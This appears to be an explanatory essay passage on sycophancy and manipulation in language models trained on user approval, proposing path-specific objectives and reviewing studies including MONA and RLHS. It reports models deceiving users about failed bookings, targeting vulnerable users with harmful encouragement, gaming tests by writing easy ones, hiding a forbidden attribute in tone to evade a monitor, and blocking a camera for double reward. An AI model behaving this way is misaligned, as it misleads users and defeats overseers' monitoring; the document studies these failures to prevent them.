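Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that designs such as path-specific objectives contain value judgments that are easy to miss, including the choice of which parts of a person a system may influence. A doctor's warning and a salesman's scare tactic can have the same causal graph, as Bob's and Diana's situations did, so the decision to allow one and block the other has to be based on something outside the graph.

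The patient could make part of that decision. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. A smoker might similarly ask the adviser to frighten him because the statistics have never been enough to make him quit. The clinic could let each patient approve or cut paths before the advice begins. The fear path could then stay open for him even if other patients cut it. But the clinic would still have to decide which requests to accept, and what to do if the smoker changed his mind once he was frightened.

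## Conversational language models

A clinic that wanted an AI adviser would probably build it on a conversational language model like the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly on approval from paid raters, who score or compare replies, and from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These people can approve of a reply because it is good or because it has changed them.

### The rater reads before she judges

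The causal diagram of this training has four nodes: the conversation so far (*C*), the model's reply (*A*), the rater's state after reading it (*Z*), and her rating (*R*). Her state includes her mood, her beliefs and her opinion of the assistant. The reply is the decision, and training maximises the rating.

- *C* → *A*: the model reads the conversation, including any hints about the person, before it replies.
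- *C* → *Z*: the rater's state also depends on what happened earlier in the conversation.
- *A* → *R*: she rates a reply higher if it serves her better as she already is.
- *A* → *Z* → *R*: the reply changes her state, and her new state changes her rating.

The last path exists even for a single reply, as it does for a single recommended post. Ward and colleagues give the example of a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. A rater who does not know the original may believe the summary is complete and therefore rate it higher.

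Developers often train the assistant on the predictions of a reward model, a program fitted to earlier ratings, instead of asking a person to rate every reply. Like the frozen preference model described earlier, this model preserves whatever effect flattery had on the people who gave those ratings.

### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users, which were also language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers trained it towards the conversations with the best feedback and away from those with the worst. They used four settings:

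| Setting | Replies | What the model learned | Why the user approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | To encourage drug use, theft or violence | She already wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with extreme views | She already held the view |
| Help with a booking | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had worked, or to talk her out of it | She believes the claim, or no longer wants to book |
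| Advice about a harmful act | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks | She tries it and enjoys it at first |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the last two settings, the model gets reward by changing what the user believes or does. In the first two, it gets reward mostly by telling her what she already wants to hear. This difference matters because path-specific objectives remove only the reward that comes from changing the user.

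The booking assistant also meets a formal definition of deception that Sahbane and colleagues take from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* by Ward, Everitt and others. One agent deceives another about a fact if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the fact, and the first agent does not share that belief. Belief is defined only by behaviour, so an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would act differently if it had observed it to be false. The user believes she has a ticket, because she would look for another one if she knew about the error. The assistant announces success despite the error, so it does not count as believing what it tells her. It causes her approval intentionally, because it would have no need to lie if she were going to approve anyway.

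Because not every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users did. Even when those users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will score it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

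Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's results on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. The researchers also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about the error, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter was worse at detecting. Both remedies left the path through the user's state in place, so the model could still learn to exploit it.

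The experiment involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the setting about harmful acts unrealistic. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce if some people reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how many people do.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

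Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but none of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and their reaction helped persuade the company to release it. Both this trial and the new reward signal relied on the judgment of people who had already read the flattering replies, so the trial was a poor check on the training. For the same reason, a company should not choose between recommenders by counting clicks.

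OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the episode to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account describes its own explanation as an early assessment. Because the update combined several changes, the episode does not show how much the clicks contributed. It also does not show whether the model changed users or only pleased them as they were. The 2026 paper *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes a similar gap in research on training from human feedback. It says that the existing evidence is mostly observational and that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both make models more sycophantic.

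### Experiments with real people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often models flatter people and how this affects them. Across 11 models, replies endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

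In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher and trusted it more. These averages alone don't show how much of the higher rating came from the stronger conviction, and a path-specific objective would need to exclude that part.

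Models can also change people's opinions when instructed to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders who had cash incentives to do well. Elite competitive debaters moved people's opinions on policy by 8.3 points out of 100, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

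Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Because the models were told to persuade, the experiment does not show that training on approval gives them that aim. But if training does reward influence, a capable model is likely to be good at it.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. They gave the model a hidden goal, and in one condition also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. How often it used such techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A developer who searches replies for these techniques and penalises them could therefore miss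 much of the model's influence on people.

### A path-specific design for an assistant

No published experiment appears to have trained a conversational language model with a path-specific objective. The method suggests a design like this:

1. Choose the delicate state. For an assistant that gives personal advice, it could include the user's mood, her confidence that she is right, her trust in the assistant and the standards by which she rates replies. Her knowledge of the subject would stay outside it, since the assistant should still gain by informing her.
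2. Choose a default reply, $\bar a$. It could acknowledge the question without praise, reassurance or alarm. A fixed program should write it, to keep the baseline independent of the model in training.
3. Ask a simulated user to read the conversation and the default reply, and estimate the state she would then be in.
4. Ask a second simulated user to rate the candidate reply *a* while keeping to that state. Developers could calibrate this simulator on ratings from real people whose states they had measured separately.
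5. Average the ratings over the possible states:

$$U(a) = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[R \mid C, a, z]\; P(z \mid C, \bar a)$$

Ordinary training on approval would instead use $P(z \mid C, a)$, the distribution of user states that the candidate reply produces. The formula relies on cross-world independence, as before. In a longer conversation, the designer must also decide whether to make a new forecast at each reply or keep using the user's initial state.

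The objective should also include a separate reward for accuracy, based on fact-checking. Otherwise the assistant could increase its reward by giving the user false information about the subject, because her knowledge is not part of the delicate state.

### One exchange

Suppose Maya tells an assistant that she shouted at her sister for arriving late to their mother's birthday dinner, and asks whether she was right. The default reply says that lateness can be upsetting and asks what happened next. A candid reply says that her annoyance was understandable but the shouting was unfair, and suggests an apology. A validating reply says that she had every right to shout. All the numbers here are invented, with ratings out of 10:

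| Reply | Rating if she has doubts | Rating if she is convinced she was right | Chance that the reply leaves her convinced | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 | 5 | 20% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Candid | 7 | 4 | 10% | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Validating | 5 | 9 | 70% | 7.8 | 5.8 |

With ordinary training, the validating reply gets the highest score, 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.8, because it usually convinces her that she was right, and she then likes being told so. The path-specific objective scores every reply as if there were a 20% chance that she was convinced she was right. The validating reply then gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8, so the assistant learns to be candid.

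Now suppose Maya was already fairly sure of herself, so that even the default reply would leave her convinced with probability 0.9. The candid reply scores 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.3 and the validating reply scores 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. The assistant therefore validates her, although it gains nothing by making her more convinced. With these ratings, the validating reply scores higher whenever the default reply would leave her convinced with probability above 2/7, or about 29%.

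A path-specific objective would therefore do little about the simulated users who already wanted encouragement or agreement, but it could help with the booking assistant. If the designer treats the user's belief about the booking as delicate and the default reply reports the error, the user in the simulation knows that the booking failed and would probably give a false claim of success a low rating.

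The developers could discourage flattery of people who already want it by using someone else's standards. For example, they could ask readers to judge Maya's account without telling them which sister wrote it. This might produce better advice, but the developers would be deciding that an outsider's view of the quarrel should count for more than Maya's.

### Rewarding each step by foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related method on language models. Its lead author also led the original work on path-specific objectives. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

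$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

The overseer considers an action's likely future effects when rating it, but the agent's reward for that action doesn't depend on what actually happens next. The researchers prove that an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. An assistant would therefore gain nothing by flattering a user in its first reply to get a better rating for its fifth.

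They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback:

- Programming: a model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.
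- Loan applications: a model summarised an application and then decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned a personal characteristic it was supposed to ignore. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide this characteristic in the tone of the summary and use it in the decision. With MONA, changing the characteristic made no difference to its decisions.
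- Boxes and a camera: in a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, and the task ends when a camera sees it do so. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent did not.

Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve sycophancy in individual replies, and that the agent can still gain by making a rater think an action will turn out well. In Maya's case, the validating reply would still score 7.8 under MONA. A developer could use MONA together with a path-specific objective, which cuts the path through Maya's state within a single reply. MONA cuts every path to later rewards, whether or not it passes through her.

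MONA can also reduce performance, because the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. The researchers developed it for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate, and do not recommend it for present ones.

### Rewarding replies by hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, took the opposite approach and showed raters a reply's consequences before asking them to judge it. They argue that a rater who hasn't seen the consequences has to predict them, and that the reply can influence her prediction.

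In their main setting, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which products have it. When they trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, it learned to falsely claim that products met the shopper's needs. Its ratings rose while the shopper's real benefit fell. In their alternative, a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome, and a rater scores the chatbot only after learning that outcome. During training, this rater was also a language model.

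They then tested chatbots trained in both ways with 200 people, who knew whether a product had met their needs when they gave the later rating:

| Training | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Later rating (out of 5) | Real benefit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The measure of benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown the difference.

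This comes close to scoring the chatbot by a judgment that its words could not affect, because developers can hide the conversation from the model that simulates outcomes. A false promise then cannot make a television look better once the shopper owns it. The reply still influences what she buys, as it should. But the rater has also read the reply, which may have changed what she wants, and hindsight does not undo that change as it corrects false expectations. If the chatbot persuaded a shopper that she needed 8K when a cheaper screen would have suited her, she would be pleased to find that her television had it.

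The two methods conflict over whether feedback should depend on outcomes. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by having a frozen model make the loan decision and checking the result. The model in training learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of the characteristic returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight might learn phrases that sway a simulated shopper. Hindsight seems safer where an outcome is easy to check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and where the simulated person's choices are hard to exploit.

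### Approved and manipulative words

A reply informs and manipulates through the same words. But developers can rewrite text, so they could have another program reduce each reply to a plain list of claims and ask people to rate the list. This would separate the reply's content from its style, much as the nicotine-free cigarette separated nicotine from the rest of the smoke. It would remove compliments and an alarming tone but keep the reply's claim that Maya had every right to shout.

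Research on persuasion suggests that much of an AI system's persuasiveness comes from the claims it makes. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when they had heard many inaccurate ones. The design above therefore includes a reward for accuracy, though an assistant could still earn it by making 37 accurate claims that all favour one side.

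### Simulated users who change their minds

The design for Maya's assistant needs a simulated user who reads a flattering reply and rates it as though it had not affected her. A language model may fail in that role because its input includes the reply, and if it was trained on conversations in which flattery worked, it may respond as the flattered people did.

Suppose the validating reply convinces a simulated Maya, who is meant to have doubts, in a fraction *s* of cases, and the candid reply never does. The validating reply's path-specific score becomes 5.8 + 3.2*s*. This exceeds the candid reply's 6.4 when *s* is above about 0.19, and the assistant learns to flatter again.

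Using the same model as both assistant and simulated user makes such errors harder to notice, because the model may make the same mistakes in both roles. Williams and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for both in most of their settings. For advice about harmful acts, they used a different model as the user because Llama's responses were not realistic enough. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in their simulated outcomes do not reward the assistant for misleading people, since those errors do not depend on what it says, but this argument doesn't cover errors in how a simulated user reacts to a reply. Akbulut and colleagues point out that tests with simulated users are only as informative as the simulation is realistic. Developers could have real people rate a random sample of replies, but this would expose those people to any flattery in the replies.

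### Aims that the final training did not reward

Before developers train a language model on approval, it has already learned from large amounts of human writing, which includes flattery and persuasion, and has usually gone through other kinds of training. Williams and colleagues say it remains somewhat unclear how much of models' sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from their initial training text. A path-specific objective in the last stage of training would stop rewarding influence on users, but it might not remove habits the model already had.

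In one run of the loan experiment, for example, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning the forbidden characteristic in its summary. With ordinary training, the model still left the characteristic out and conveyed it covertly through the summary's tone. They think the model already tended not to mention it, and that this tendency shaped what it learned. They also warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may exploit its reward in ways that its reinforcement learning did not directly encourage.

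A model's stated reasons may not reveal what it has learned. After the therapy training, Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even though it had not written such reasoning during training. This reasoning may not describe how it produced the advice. Developers would learn more by changing one detail about the user, such as whether she seems easy to persuade, and comparing the replies.

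After training, people can also instruct a model to influence others, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. A model with no learned tendency to change users' minds might still follow such an instruction from a political campaign or a shop. To prevent that, its developers would have to either train it to refuse or restrict who can give it instructions.
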